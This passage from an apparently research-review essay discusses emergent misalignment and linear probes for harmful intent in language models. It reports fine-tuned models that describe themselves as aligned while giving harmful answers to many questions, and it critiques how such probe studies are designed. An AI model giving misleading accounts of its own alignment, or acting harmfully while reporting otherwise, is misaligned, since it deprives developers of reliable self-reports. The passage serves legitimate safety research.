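The meaning of the extra words is less clear. The judge received only the prompt, its hazard category and the word, so it could not determine whether "phishing" was in the list because the model was identifying a scam or because it was close to describing how to run one. The researchers also did not alter the activations, so the study doesn't show that the words affect behaviour.

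The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of harmful content, because the copies first trained on harmful answers had an extra round of training on the same prompts. A third copy first trained on harmless answers to those prompts would show whether the content mattered. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that equal refusal rates don't guarantee equal internal states.

### Probes on models that already had safety training

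Fine-tuning a chat model on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) produced six such models from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, gave them descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, and asked which fitted them better.

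The models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description of themselves in at least 96% of trials. Those fine-tuned on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, so a developer who relied on these descriptions would have passed all three. Yet over ten attempts per question, the insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the security model to 97% and the legal model to 92%.

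In a preliminary analysis, linear probes could decode both harmful behaviour and self-assessment from the activations. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model, and probes trained on one model worked well on the others. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the models encode the two independently. This is consistent with the models' behaviour, but the perpendicular directions are weak evidence of independence, because even random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular. The probes were also trained on tasks with different formats. Steering along one direction and measuring the effect on the other behaviour would be a more direct test.

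The transfer between models is more useful because it suggests that fine-tuning on different harmful material preserves a shared representation or changes it in similar ways. A developer might therefore not need a new probe for every version of a model. But all six models came from the same instruction-tuned parent, and the shared representation could have formed at any stage of the parent's training.

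Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained linear probes to detect harmful intent from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated anything. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.9 in all five models tested, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on some early layers also scored about 0.9. Those scores may mostly reflect differences in wording, as the high scores of the earliest Olmo 3 checkpoints apparently did.

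When the probe's score indicates high risk during fine-tuning, the training method of Goel and colleagues keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. The training procedure's use of this harm signal is not evidence that the model itself uses it.

These results cannot be attributed to pretraining. Four of the five models are instruct versions, and the fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with only 0.33% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, which suggests that it had also had safety training. The models that Zhao and colleagues studied and the Claude models in the swapping experiments had safety training too. The closest evidence on whether base models use encoded distinctions still comes from Yu and colleagues, who shifted questionnaire ratings by steering moral foundations but did not test responses to danger.

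Researchers could fill this gap by asking a base model and its chat version Zhao and colleagues' harm question, with a few worked examples in the prompt so that the base model answers in the right form. If a harmfulness direction taken from the base model changed its answers about harm, and random directions of the same length did not, this would show the model can use a distinction it learned from prediction alone.
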